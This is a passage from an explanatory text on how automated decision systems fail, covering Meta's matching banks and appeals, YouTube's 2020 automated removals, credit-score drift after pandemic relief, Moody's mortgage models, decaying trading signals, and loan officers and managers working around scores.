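The figure for the last quarter of 2025 comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which also mentions a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. Measured prevalence roughly tripled over eighteen months. Meta attributes some of this increase to its policy change, but the new labelling and the news make it impossible to say how much. Meta has also begun to use more advanced AI models for enforcement, as its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes, so the 2026 figures reflect a different system.

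An outside count looks much worse than Meta's figures. *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. This need not contradict Meta's figures, because Meta's prevalence measure counts only what its current rules forbid, and Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, the same month it raised its thresholds. The Center can still count comments that Meta stopped counting when it began to allow them.

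### How a matching bank copies a decision

Platforms often skip the classifier for images and videos that people post repeatedly. Meta keeps what it calls Media Matching Service banks, which are lists of items that reviewers have already judged. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a digital-rights group, such a bank probably works by turning each listed image into a short string of characters called a hash, and doing the same to every image that users upload. If two hashes match, the images are almost certainly the same. A good hash still matches after small changes such as a watermark or a rotation, but superimposed text will usually prevent a match.

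A match doesn't show why somebody posted the image. The reason hardly matters for pictures of child sexual abuse, which are illegal almost everywhere in any context, but it matters a great deal for a photograph of a massacre, which one person may post to celebrate the killers and another to report the crime.

Copying also changes the pattern of errors. Suppose reviewers are wrong 5 percent of the time. If they judge 10,000 different images, they will make about 500 mistakes. If they judge one image and a bank applies their decision to 10,000 copies, there is a 95 percent chance of no mistakes and a 5 percent chance of 10,000. The expected number is the same, so the threshold formula gives the same answer for one copy as for 10,000. But checking the decision again still takes only one review, and it could now prevent 10,000 errors. Meta requires two reviewers to agree before an item enters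 some of its banks. For an image that is spreading fast, a third or fourth review would add little work.

A bank can also keep applying a decision after the organization has changed its mind. In October 2023 Meta banned all footage of Hamas taking hostages in its attack on Israel, and listed the videos so that its software would remove copies. According to the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, victims' families then began sharing the videos to raise awareness, and Meta decided to allow this behind a warning screen, at first only for accounts that already received extra review. It extended this to everyone on November 16, but only for new posts. One user had shared such a video about a week after the attack to show people its horror, and that post stayed down until the Board took up the case.

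### One cartoon and 215 appeals

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing in Colombia, a Facebook user replied to a post with a cartoon. It imitated the national police crest but showed three officers beating a person on the ground, with a motto that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". In January 2022, Meta's software removed the comment, which only three people had ever viewed. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains that a reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank of images tied to criminal organizations, and that the software can check old posts as well as new ones against such banks.

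The user appealed. Meta upheld the removal but said instead that the cartoon broke its rule against inciting violence. It later admitted that neither rule applied.

Meta also removed the same cartoon when other people posted it. Users appealed 215 of these removals, and Meta's reviewers decided 210 of the appeals, or 98 percent, in the user's favor. Each successful appeal restored one copy, but the image stayed in the bank and the software went on removing others. An automatic alert about the appeals reached Meta's engineers around the time of the removal in this case, but nobody had acted on it when the Board raised the case a month later. Meta then took the cartoon out of the bank and reversed the remaining removals and penalties. The Board knows the total number of removals, but Meta barred it from publishing the figure.

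Meta could have caught the mistake much sooner. Suppose that when an image does belong in the bank, reviewers still wrongly grant 5 percent of appeals. If they decide independently, the chance that at least four of the first five appeals succeed is

5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00003

or about 3 in 100,000. A rule that suspended any image after four successes in five appeals would almost never suspend one by mistake, and would very probably have suspended the cartoon after five appeals.

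Meta has since moved toward a rule of this kind. It said in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, a page last updated in June 2023, that it expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". This pauses a listing for human review after a small number of successful appeals, if they make up a reasonable share of the total. Meta was also testing periodic sweeps for wrongly listed items. When reviewers find one, they can move it to an "ignore" bank, which protects later copies from removal. Some established banks already flagged listings with many appeals within 48 hours.

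But each bank has its own team and standards, and Meta declined to set one deadline for all of them. It also refused to publish error rates for the banks, arguing that they would mislead because a later step may correct an earlier mistake. That is sometimes true, but for the cartoon the later step was the appeal, which corrected the mistake only for users who appealed. Meta did set up a working group to improve how it runs the banks. It began publishing precision in 2025, but the measure combines most of its enforcement and so can't show whether a particular bank has improved.

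### YouTube with fewer reviewers in 2020

Platforms rarely withdraw human review, so it is usually hard to tell how much it contributes. In March 2020, the pandemic kept many of YouTube's reviewers from working, so the company let its software remove more videos without a person checking them first. In a post that August, YouTube said it had to choose between removing too little and removing too much, and chose the latter. For violent extremism and child safety, it knowingly accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

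YouTube's transparency reports give approximate totals for the quarters before and after the change.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | about 50% |

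Users were hardly more likely to appeal than before, but their appeals were twice as likely to succeed. In September the Financial Times reported that YouTube was bringing back human moderators, and removals fell to about 7.9 million in the third quarter.

This natural experiment has flaws. During lockdowns, people uploaded different videos, and YouTube introduced new rules about medical misinformation. It also assigned extra staff to appeals, which could have changed how many succeeded. Still, the success rate of appeals suddenly doubled, as one would expect if the software was removing videos that reviewers would previously have spared. To judge whether the change was worthwhile, YouTube would need to know how many of the additional 5.3 million removals were correct and how much harm those videos would have done, which the totals do not show.

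### What appeals leave out

The 161,000 reinstated videos are a reasonable minimum for YouTube's wrongful removals that quarter, if its reviewers judged the appeals well. If the appealed videos were typical of all removals, the total would be nearer 5.6 million. The range is wide because more than 97 percent of removals drew no appeal, and people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

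The success rate of appeals can be a misleading measure of accuracy. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 200 of them wrongly. If 10 percent of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 1 percent of the others do, there are 28 appeals and 20 succeed, a rate of 71 percent. In another country the software is equally inaccurate, but the appeal form is badly translated and only 2 percent of wrongly treated users fill it in, while the others still appeal at 1 percent. Now 4 of 12 appeals succeed, or 33 percent, which makes the software look more accurate in the second country.

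The number of appeals is no easier to interpret. Meta reported fewer appeals and restored posts in early 2025, which fits its claim to have made fewer mistakes, but it had also removed less content. Dividing restored posts by appeals doesn't give the share of appeals that succeeded, because Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* also counts posts that the company restored without an appeal. And if software decides the appeal, as it did for the hospital video, it may only repeat the original error.

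Appeals are most useful for finding particular faults. A cluster of successful appeals about one image, as with the cartoon, is strong evidence that the image should not have been listed. Users can also supply context that a classifier lacks. According to the Board's review of automation, Meta received more than seven million appeals over hate speech in February 2024, and eight in ten of those appealing used a new option to explain themselves. Of these, one in three said the post was a joke, and one in five said it was meant to raise awareness. The answers suggest where to look for mistakes, even though some were surely excuses.

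Missed violations rarely appear in appeal statistics, because a user whose abusive post stays up has no reason to appeal. Someone else has to report the post and then contest the platform's refusal to remove it. The Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* describes three posts supporting Palestinians that users wanted Meta to remove. Software closed all three appeals without human review. The Board agreed that the posts should stay up, but software could close a justified complaint in the same way. A team that judges its thresholds by appeals will therefore hear mostly about wrongful removals, and may keep raising the thresholds without seeing the violations it misses.

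Random samples avoid this bias. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company has people relabel a sample of removed items, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to break ties. Prevalence estimates also use labelled samples, which can include violations that nobody reported. But both measures depend on the labellers. When Meta changed the labellers' training in 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent, an increase the company attributed to the labelling.

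## When conditions change and the model keeps its assumptions

The lender in the earlier examples chose a threshold of 620 because, in its records, 5 percent of people with that score had fallen behind on their payments. If the economy changes and that share rises to 8 percent, the software will keep approving people at 620. The lender may not notice for some time, because a rise in its overall default rate can have other causes.

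### A change in the cases or in what they mean

Suppose the lender divides its borrowers into a lower band, with scores from 620 to 679, and an upper band of 680 and above. Its overall default rate is the average of the two bands' rates, weighted by the share of borrowers in each.

| | Share of borrowers in the lower band | Default rate, lower band | Default rate, upper band | Overall default rate |
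|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 20% | 4% | 1% | 1.6% |
| After a change in case mix | 60% | 4% | 1% | 2.8% |
| After concept drift | 20% | 8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The case mix might change because a rival lender closes and its customers, who mostly have lower scores, come to this one. Each score still carries the same risk, so each approval satisfies the lender's 5 percent rule, but the lender will lose more money and should set more aside. Concept drift is a change in what the same facts predict. For example, the same kinds of people apply, but rents have risen and applicants in the lower band now default twice as often. The software then approves many people whom the lender's rule excludes.

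The overall rate is 2.8 percent in both cases, so the lender can't use it to decide whether to raise the threshold. Statistics that detect a changed case mix would miss the concept drift, because the mix hasn't changed since launch. The lender has to compare default rates within each band, and it needs two years to learn whether a new borrower has defaulted. A changed mix can also do harm. In the earlier example of self-employed applicants, divergence rose because the new cases were of a kind the score had always handled badly.

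### Credit scores after pandemic relief

The pandemic changed the mix of borrowers and what their scores implied about risk. US unemployment reached almost 15 percent in the second quarter of 2020. High unemployment had previously come with many missed payments, but Cherry, Jiang and colleagues (2021) found that delinquency, or lateness in paying debts, fell from 3 to 1.8 percent. They suggest that forbearance, which let people postpone payments, may explain why defaults didn't rise. A model that relied on the past link between unemployment and default would have predicted far too many defaults.

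Relief also raised the scores, because credit reports showed postponed payments as if borrowers had made them. Surane's *Fed: Almighty credit score isn't as reliable POST-COVID* describes a Federal Reserve analysis in which scores rose by an average of 14 points for homeowners who postponed mortgage payments and 7 points for those who did not. According to the newsletter Fintech Takes, the average score of student-loan borrowers who had been behind rose 74 points, from 501 to 575. In 2022 another program changed the status of about 1.9 million borrowers' student loans from defaulted to current. A regulator's analysis found no effect on how often those borrowers fell behind on other loans.

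If everyone's credit score rises by 10 points while their finances stay the same, a person who now scores 620 used to score 610. A lender that keeps its threshold at 620 has in effect lowered it by 10 points.

Something like this happened with credit cards, according to *Credit card delinquencies are higher than in 2019*, an analysis by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator. From 2014 to 2019, people who got a new card had, on average, a higher credit score than about 50 percent of consumers. By 2021 that figure had dropped to 42 percent, partly because card companies accepted lower scores and partly because other people's scores had risen. About 8 percent of the cards issued in 2016 were seriously late after four years, while cards issued in 2021 reached 8 percent in just over two. When the CFPB reweighted the newer cards to match the 2016–2019 mix of credit score ranks, almost all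 of the difference disappeared.

Whether this was a change in case mix or concept drift depends on how a card company describes its customers. If it describes them by rank, the case mix changed, because companies had lent to people further down the list, whose risk was much the same as before. If it describes them by score, part of the change was concept drift, because a score of 650 now belonged to somebody lower on the list. Banks had reported in 2020 that they were tightening their standards, so some probably didn't realize how much risk they were taking. But the CFPB could not rule out that lenders wanted the extra risk, in which case their systems were working as intended. Card companies have since become more cautious. The Boston Fed's *Are Recently Issued Credit Card Accounts More Risky?* found that by the end of 2024, the average score of new account holders was above its pre-pandemic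 level.

Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024) report in *The Effects of Credit Score Migration* that the share of borrowers with subprime scores (below 620) fell from about 23 to 18 percent during the pandemic. In the third quarter of 2023, payments were late on 15.2 percent of subprime car-loan debt, up from about 12 percent at the end of 2019. When the researchers classified borrowers by their scores from the end of 2019, the 2023 rate was 10.4 percent. For credit cards, the rate was 15.4 percent with current scores and 9.5 percent with the old ones. Many of the sounder borrowers had moved out of the subprime group, so a score below 620 indicated more risk than before. Driscoll and colleagues warn against treating the lower figures as the true ones, because using old scores leaves out the effect of people whose credit got worse after 2019.

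The most recent data show little further change except among weaker borrowers. Adams, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates*, report that credit-card delinquency was flat or falling in every score group through the third quarter of 2025, while car-loan delinquency rose slightly for borrowers with scores below 720. The pandemic rise in scores had been gradually reversing. In the fall of 2026, the scoring company FICO found that serious mortgage delinquency had increased only in the lowest score bands, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Stable Credit Scores Mask Growing Mortgage Affordability Divide*. The average score was 714, one point lower than a year earlier, so a lender that watched only the average would have seen almost no change.

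For student borrowers, the distortion reversed in 2025, when missed payments began to appear on credit reports again. The New York Fed estimated that more than nine million people would face significant drops in their credit scores. A FICO executive told Kelley Blue Book that about two million people with car loans had a student-loan delinquency added to their files in the first quarter, and that one in five of them lost 100 points or more. Many kept up their car payments. A car lender with a fixed score cutoff would have started to reject some people whose car-loan records had not changed. Those rejections may have been justified, because the missed student payments were real and the earlier scores had not reflected them.

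FICO says that the odds of repayment at a given score peaked early in the pandemic and then moved back toward earlier levels, but that its scores still separated good risks from bad ones. VantageScore's *The Dangerous Myth of “Credit Score Inflation”* shows that people with a given score in March 2009, during a deep recession, defaulted much more often than people with the same score in 2017 or 2018. Both companies have an interest in defending the scores they sell, but the CFPB's reweighting supports the claim that scores still ranked borrowers by risk, because people at the same rank defaulted at about the same rate before and after the pandemic. A lender can therefore usually keep the score if it uses recent loans to re-estimate the risk at each score.

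### How Moody's rated mortgage securities

Moody's, one of the three largest US credit-rating agencies, revised its models repeatedly before the 2008 financial crisis and still misjudged thousands of mortgage securities. *Algorithmic Routines and Dynamic Inertia* (Omidvar, Safavi and Glaser, 2023) reconstructs the episode from testimony, interviews and internal emails that government investigators collected.

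To create these securities, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors the right to the payments. They divided each pool into slices, called tranches, and the junior tranches took losses first. Suppose a pool contains $100 million of loans, and the junior tranches make up $10 million of it. Investors in the $90 million senior tranche lose nothing until losses on the loans pass $10 million. If a model predicts losses of no more than $8 million even in a bad recession, the senior tranche looks safe enough for the top rating, AAA. If losses then reach $20 million, investors in the senior tranche lose $10 million.

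The issuer sent Moody's a spreadsheet that described every loan. An analyst ran it through the model, which estimated the pool's losses and the cushion a AAA rating would require. After discussing the deal with the issuer, the analyst recommended a rating to a committee, which voted on it. Moody's then checked an updated spreadsheet, published the rating and monitored how the loans performed.

While Moody's followed this procedure, the loans changed a great deal.

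| | 1996–2000 | 2000–2003 | 2004–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the subprime mortgage market | $70 billion (1996) | $160 billion (2000) | $520 billion (2004) |
| Share of subprime loans sold on as securities | 40% (1996) | 56% (2000) | 66% (2004) |
| Mortgages with little or no documentation | under 2% | around 2% | over 27% |
| Impairments | 12 (1999) | 34 (2003) | 1,504 (2007) |

Lenders that once kept their loans now sold many of them, so they had less to lose if a borrower could not pay. Securities also became more complicated, typically with six tranches instead of two.

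Starting in 1996, Moody's rated mortgage pools with a model that drew on loans from 1987 to 1992. In 2003 it introduced M3, which used newer data on more than 500,000 large loans to borrowers with good credit and simulated how the loans would perform in different economic conditions. In 2006 it added M3 Subprime, which reused M3's simulation of the economy. In July 2007 Moody's downgraded 399 subprime securities issued the previous year, and three months later it downgraded another 2,506 tranches. By the middle of 2008 it had downgraded 83 percent of its AAA-rated mortgage tranches.

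### Four ways to keep an old assumption

Omidvar and colleagues call this "dynamic inertia" because Moody's kept changing its models without changing the important assumptions. They identify four mechanisms behind it.

In "bounded retheorization", an organization responds to a major change in the world with minor adjustments. Both new models kept the existing link between house prices in each state and defaults, and neither allowed for a large nationwide fall in prices. Jay Siegel, who worked on the models, told investigators that a historical relationship was "almost like a legal precedent". The chief credit officer testified that years of success "may have induced managers to merely fine-tune the existing system". Omidvar and colleagues also say that Moody's derived its loss curves for subprime loans from loans to safer borrowers. But Moody's said the subprime model drew on data from about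 2 million subprime loans, so it is unclear how much the model depended on the safer ones.

Moody's also continued to trust its inputs, which the researchers call "sedimentation of assumptions". In 2003 it wrote that better technology was giving lenders tighter control over their lending, and it kept this view as documentation disappeared. Before 2007 it did not think it needed the results of checks on the loan files because "we believed in the accuracy of the information", as the analyst David Teicher put it. Credit scores remained Moody's main predictor of default, even though some borrowers had learned how to raise theirs. A member of a senior credit committee called the decline in lending standards "the elephant sitting on the table" and said it never came up in the committee.

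The third mechanism is "simulation of the unknown future". M3 ran each loan through 1,250 simulated economic futures, with different paths for unemployment, interest rates and house prices. The software calculated each simulated quarter from the ones before it, starting from recent history, which contained no national fall in house prices. Suppose a pool has loans from five states, each with a 10 percent chance of a severe fall. The chance that all five happen together is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, if the falls are independent, but 1 in 10 if a single national slump would cause them all. Moody's did include correlations between states, but it had no national slump from which to estimate them. Running another thousand scenarios from the same history would not have helped much. House prices then fell by 38 percent nationally, by Siegel's figure. Roger Stein, who helped develop the models, had warned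 in a 2006 email that not fixing the simulation would create "a growing number of inconsistencies".

Finally, nobody was responsible for the model as a whole ("specialized compartmentalization"). Mathematicians built the simulation, analysts chose many of the settings, and committees decided what to do with the results. Siegel said few people understood how the model worked. When it predicted lower losses than the analysts thought right, the developers raised the predictions by changing other settings, such as how many borrowers would repay early. Stein complained in 2007 that ad hoc rules were leading the firm toward "models that ape analysts' expectations". A model adjusted until it agrees with the analysts can't serve as a check on them. Committees also applied different standards. According to another 2007 email, the extra cushion that committee chairs required to raise a bond to AAA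 ranged from 10 percent to a third of the bond's size.

### Inertia or incentives

The researchers chose Moody's because its failure was extreme. The case can show that the four mechanisms occurred and how they worked together, but not how often they lead to disaster. Many organizations adjust their models gradually, rely on past data and divide work among specialists, and most of them do not fail like this. The models also can't be the source of every bad rating, since M3 Subprime arrived only in 2006 and committees rated deals mainly by comparing them with earlier ones until the end of that year. The older method had a similar flaw because it also assumed that new loans would behave like old ones.

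A simpler explanation is that the banks whose securities Moody's rated also paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere. Some evidence in the case supports this. The chief credit officer said that managers wanted the system to be "more efficient, more profitable, cheaper, more versatile", a list that omits accuracy. In 2007 a committee accepted a smaller cushion on a Citigroup deal than M3 Subprime had indicated, and Moody's downgraded many of Citigroup's tranches within a year. According to Warwick Business School's *Moody blues*, Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay $864 million to settle allegations by the federal government, 21 states and the District of Columbia that it had inflated ratings. A settlement is not a court's finding, but the amount suggests more than an honest modeling error.

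Incentives do not explain everything. If they did, the committees' adjustments would nearly always have favored the banks, but committees sometimes added to the cushion when they distrusted a lender, and Moody's raised its general requirements as the market grew. Still, a firm could make all of these adjustments without asking whether house prices might fall everywhere, which was probably the question that would have lost it the most business. Incentives look at least as important as the four mechanisms, and the two explanations fit together, because the fees gave managers a reason to avoid that question and the division of work made it easier to do so.

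As with Facebook's formula, it would help to know which alternatives managers turned down, especially whether they rejected much harsher assumptions for commercial reasons.

### Why trading signals fade

A profitable trading rule can stop working when other investors learn of it and start using it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 variables that academic papers had found to predict stock returns. Compared with their returns in the original study's data, portfolios based on these variables earned 26 percent less after that data ended and 58 percent less after the study was published. A signal that earned 10 percent a year in the original data would therefore earn 7.4 percent between the end of the data and publication, and 4.2 percent afterward.

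Part of such a decline comes from overfitting, or mistaking luck for a pattern. If researchers test 1,000 worthless signals at the usual 5 percent level of significance, about 50 will look real, and their profits will vanish in new data. McLean and Pontiff attribute at most 26 percentage points of the decline to overfitting, since some investors may have been using the signals before publication. They attribute the other 32 points to investors who learned about the signals from the papers. McLean told Fortune (2012) that this trading moves prices closer to what the companies are worth, which leaves less profit for anyone who follows the signal later.

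Other results also suggest copying. Returns were higher for signals that rely on risky or thinly traded stocks, where copying is more expensive. McLean and Pontiff also found that after publication, portfolios based on one published signal moved more closely with portfolios based on others, as one would expect if the same investors had started to trade them all. Overfitting would not produce that change. According to a CFA Institute summary (2016), returns fall quickly when a pattern is clear and pays off soon, such as the tendency of small companies' shares to do well in January. A noisy pattern, such as the advantage of cheap "value" stocks, can take decades to play out.

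The division between overfitting and copying is less certain than the figures suggest. In a 2013 draft that covered 82 signals, McLean and Pontiff put the declines at about 10 and 35 percent, and the smaller one was not statistically different from zero. *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a later paper on the site of the investment firm CFM, found that the year of publication alone explained 30 percent of the variation in how much signals declined. Each year's newly published signals lost 5 percentage points more of their risk-adjusted performance than the previous year's. This could be because more money was invested in them or because researchers were testing more ideas before publishing one. The paper's other important variables, such as the number of operations needed to calculate a signal, relate directly to overfitting. Signals found by mechanically searching company accounts,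 with no published theory behind them, have also faded by about as much as published ones. So copying by readers of academic journals may explain less of the decline than McLean and Pontiff thought.

For a fund, an overfitted rule is an initial gap, because the pattern was never real, while copying by rivals causes drift.

Suppose a fund buys shares in companies that report higher profits than analysts had forecast, because its founders believe that other investors take weeks to react to good news. Once enough rivals buy within minutes, the price has already risen by the time the fund's program runs at the end of the day. The program keeps buying these shares even though the founders' reason for buying them no longer holds. The fund may now mostly own what its rivals own, and lose money when they all sell at once.

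A fund may keep a weakened strategy for years because returns are noisy. Suppose the strategy's annual return has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the fund wants a difference of two standard errors before it draws a conclusion. To detect a fall from 10 to 4.2 percent, it needs (2 × 10/5.8)², or about 12 years of data. To show that a 4.2 percent return is better than zero, it needs (2 × 10/4.2)², or about 23 years. Dropping strategies after two bad years would avoid the wait, but the fund would also lose many good ones. It could learn faster by testing the reason behind the strategy, for example by measuring how quickly prices now react to profit reports.

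### Zillow's quicker feedback

In 2018, the property website Zillow started buying homes to renovate and resell, using its Zestimate software to predict what each would sell for. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Predictive Models Can Lose the Plot*, the model failed to adjust to a more volatile market in 2021, and Zillow lost an average of $25,000 on every home it sold in the last quarter of that year. The home-buying business lost $881 million in 2021, and Zillow closed it.

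These figures don't show how much of the loss came from the software and how much from managers' decisions about what to bid and how fast to expand. Zillow could compare its prediction with the actual price each time it resold a home, usually within months of the purchase, and it bore the loss itself. Moody's had to wait for borrowers to default, and its errors mostly cost other people money. By the time Zillow got this feedback, though, it already owned other homes that it had bought based on the same predictions.

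## How customers and staff work around a score

Some borrowers learned to raise the credit scores that Moody's relied on. Applicants and staff supply much of the information that goes into a score, and staff often decide how to act on it. Both can therefore get results the organization did not want, even when the software works as designed.

### Loan officers who retyped the facts

A large European bank tried to take its loan officers' judgment out of consumer lending. Its software rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), using only recorded facts such as income, debts and an outside credit score. It rejected anyone whose rating was worse than a cut-off. Officers could not overrule a rejection, but they typed in the facts, and they could change an entry and ask for a new rating as often as they liked.

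Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, obtained records of 242,011 applications from May 2008 to June 2010, including all 442,255 attempts to get a rating. The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt for each application. A separate risk-management system stored every attempt, but the loan officers generally did not know this.

In May 2009 a loan officer entered an application for 4,000 euros from a customer who owed 23,000 euros and earned 1,900 euros a month. The software returned a score of 12, one step short of passing. The officer raised the income to 1,950 euros and cut the debts to 10,000, and the application passed with an 11. The officer then changed the debts to 19,000, and the application failed again. The officer put them back to 10,000 and booked the loan.

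Officers had good reason to do this. Their bonus, which could reach a quarter of their salary, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether borrowers repaid. The bank also ranked them against each other at least once a week. In January 2009 its managers, worried about the economy, tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but did not change the sales targets. Officers then made more attempts on applications that first scored 12, 13 or 14, which would have passed a month earlier. They made about as many attempts as before on applications that still passed.

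Some repeated attempts could have been honest corrections of typing errors. But just inside the cut-off, borrowers with several attempts repaid less reliably than others with the same final rating, which suggests that not all the attempts were corrections.

| Period | Final rating | Default rate, one or two attempts | Default rate, more than two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–December 2008 | 14 (the cut-off) | 7.09% | 12.15% |
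| January 2009–June 2010 | 11 (the cut-off) | 7.83% | 10.11% |

These are defaults within a year. At better ratings, where officers didn't need extra attempts to get a loan through, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. Defaults were also more common when the attempts followed each other quickly, and when officers had lowered an applicant's debts or expenses. Officers could lower these by leaving something out, but they needed a document to add income.

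Berg, Puri and Rocholl estimate in the published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), that these incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. The practice was widespread, and officers who were behind on their results did more of it toward the end of the year.

The bank's managers had tightened the cut-off by three steps, but some of the people they meant to exclude still got loans, and the records listed them as 11s. These misrecorded ratings also distort the data for the next model. If a quarter of the borrowers at 11 had more than two attempts, the default rate for that rating would be 0.75 × 7.83 + 0.25 × 10.11, or 8.4 percent, and an analyst would overestimate the risk of the borrowers who belonged there.

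Paying loan officers by volume causes problems with or without a strict cut-off. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied a controlled experiment in which a company switched loan officers from a fixed salary to volume-based pay. The officers made 31 percent more loans, loan size rose by 15 percent, and the default rate rose by 28 percent. Removing officers' discretion over the final decision doesn't solve this problem if they still enter the data.

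### Why a default model failed once lenders could sell their loans

Lenders can also undermine a model without entering anything false. Suppose 100 people with the same credit score and down payment apply for mortgages. Eighty have a 5 percent chance of default, and the other 20 have a 50 percent chance for reasons that aren't in any record, such as a job that is about to end. The lender intends to keep the loans, so it pays an officer to interview everyone, and the officer identifies and rejects the risky 20. An analyst later studies the loans, finds that people with this score and down payment default 5 percent of the time, and builds a model from that rate.

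Then investors start buying the loans. They can check the score and the down payment but not the officer's impressions, so they pay the same price for every loan with those recorded facts. The interviews now cost the lender money and bring in nothing, and every rejected applicant is a lost sale. The lender stops interviewing and lends to all 100. The default rate rises to

(80 × 5 + 20 × 50) / 100 = 14 percent

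and the model still predicts 5 percent, even though every entry in its data is accurate.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, modeled this mechanism mathematically and tested it on subprime mortgages issued from 1997 to 2006. In their theory, investors expect lenders to stop checking borrowers, so they pay less for the loans. A lender that kept interviewing borrowers could not prove it and would get the same low price as other lenders.

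Lenders sold about 30 percent of new subprime loans to investors in 1997 and almost 85 percent in 2006. In 1997, borrowers who looked alike on paper often paid different interest rates, as would be expected if lenders were also using unrecorded information. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios (the size of the loan relative to the value of the home) explained only about 3 percent of the variation in rates that year, but almost half by 2006. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) conclude in *The failure of models that predict failure* that lenders came to set rates using only the facts they reported to investors, and ignored other information about whether a borrower would repay.

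The researchers then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. It predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001 to 2006. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9 percent defaulted within two years, compared with a prediction of about 6 percent. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and small down payments, and larger for those with little documentation. These are the cases where an interview would have been most useful. As a check, they fitted a model to low-documentation loans from the first part of the early period and used it to predict defaults on those from 1999 and 2000. Its average error was about zero.

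Falling house prices also pushed up defaults, but the model already underpredicted defaults on loans made from 2001 to 2004, when prices were rising. When the researchers kept refitting the model to newer data and added the later change in house prices, about half of the error remained. They did not know how many loans each lender sold, so they could not compare lenders that sold most of their loans with lenders that kept them. Something else that changed over the same years could account for part of the remaining error.

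Economists call this kind of failure the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that relationships in past data can break down when a new policy changes how people behave. The critique is closely related to Goodhart's law. A lender's or rating agency's own business partners can therefore cause concept drift, which will be worst for the customers whose records contain the least information.

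### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Many organizations let staff override the software because staff sometimes have information that the software lacks. Even an officer who is less accurate than the software overall can improve its decisions by overriding it in the right cases. Suppose the software decides 90 percent of loan applications correctly, an officer working alone decides 80 percent correctly, and their errors are independent. In 100 applications, they will disagree on 26. The software is right in 18 of those and the officer in 8, so an officer who overrides every time cuts accuracy from 90 to 80 percent. If the officer instead overrides only in ten cases where a visit turned up something new, and is right in seven of them, accuracy rises to 94 percent.

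Hoffman, Kahn and Li found in *Discretion in Hiring* (2015) that hiring managers often chose badly. They studied 15 firms that recruited for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-center work. The typical worker left after 99 days, and the first weeks were paid training, so the firms were eager to hire people who would stay. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and encouraged managers to consider the result but didn't require it. Workers hired after a location adopted the test stayed longer.

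The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired someone over a better-rated applicant who went without a job. They divided this count by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. Suppose three green applicants, two yellows and one red compete for two jobs, and the manager hires a green and a yellow. This makes two exceptions, because the yellow was hired over two greens. The maximum is seven, which would result from hiring the red over four better-rated applicants and a yellow over three. The manager's exception rate is therefore 2/7, or about 29 percent. The average in the study was 22 percent.

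Among 445 managers, those who made exceptions to the hiring test at a rate one standard deviation higher hired people who left 6 to 7 percent sooner. The test also lengthened employment less at locations where managers often ignored it. The gain was about 26 percent at a location with an average exception rate, but only about 9 percent where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

At the firms that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that managers' exceptions brought in more productive workers, which might have made up for shorter stays. They also looked at applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired in a later month. Among these, greens stayed roughly 14 percent longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows 12 percent longer. Greens passed over in favor of yellows stayed only 4 percent longer, a difference that could easily be chance.

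The firms' records don't show job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases in which the green applicants said no. This is less of a concern because the result held when the researchers looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as jobs. Nobody assigned discretion to managers at random, though, and some exceptions may have been good decisions even if exceptions led to worse results on average. The researchers suggest that a firm might limit the number of exceptions instead of banning them, which would push managers to save them for the cases they feel surest about.

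### When lenders' overrides helped

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) randomly assigned discretion among 428 lenders, which were companies that let business customers pay later. All the lenders used a platform whose software scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. In December 2018, the platform gave half of them a slider to move the limit up or down and told them to use it to incorporate their expertise and private information.

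Lenders with the slider departed further from the recommendations, mostly by moving credit between customers rather than extending more in total. Over the next two months, late payment fell 13 percent more in their portfolios than in those of lenders without the slider. The improvement came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the software had little information. For public companies, and for private ones with social media accounts, the software did as well without the extra adjustments.

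Discretion led to worse payment among customers who bought from many competing suppliers. But lenders with the slider also saw their orders grow much faster, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. If so, these overrides brought decisions closer to the lenders' intended judgment, because the software only predicted who would pay late, while the lenders also cared about sales. Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions. Lenders also often departed from the recommended limits before the experiment, so the study measures the effect of added discretion rather than the effect of having any at all.

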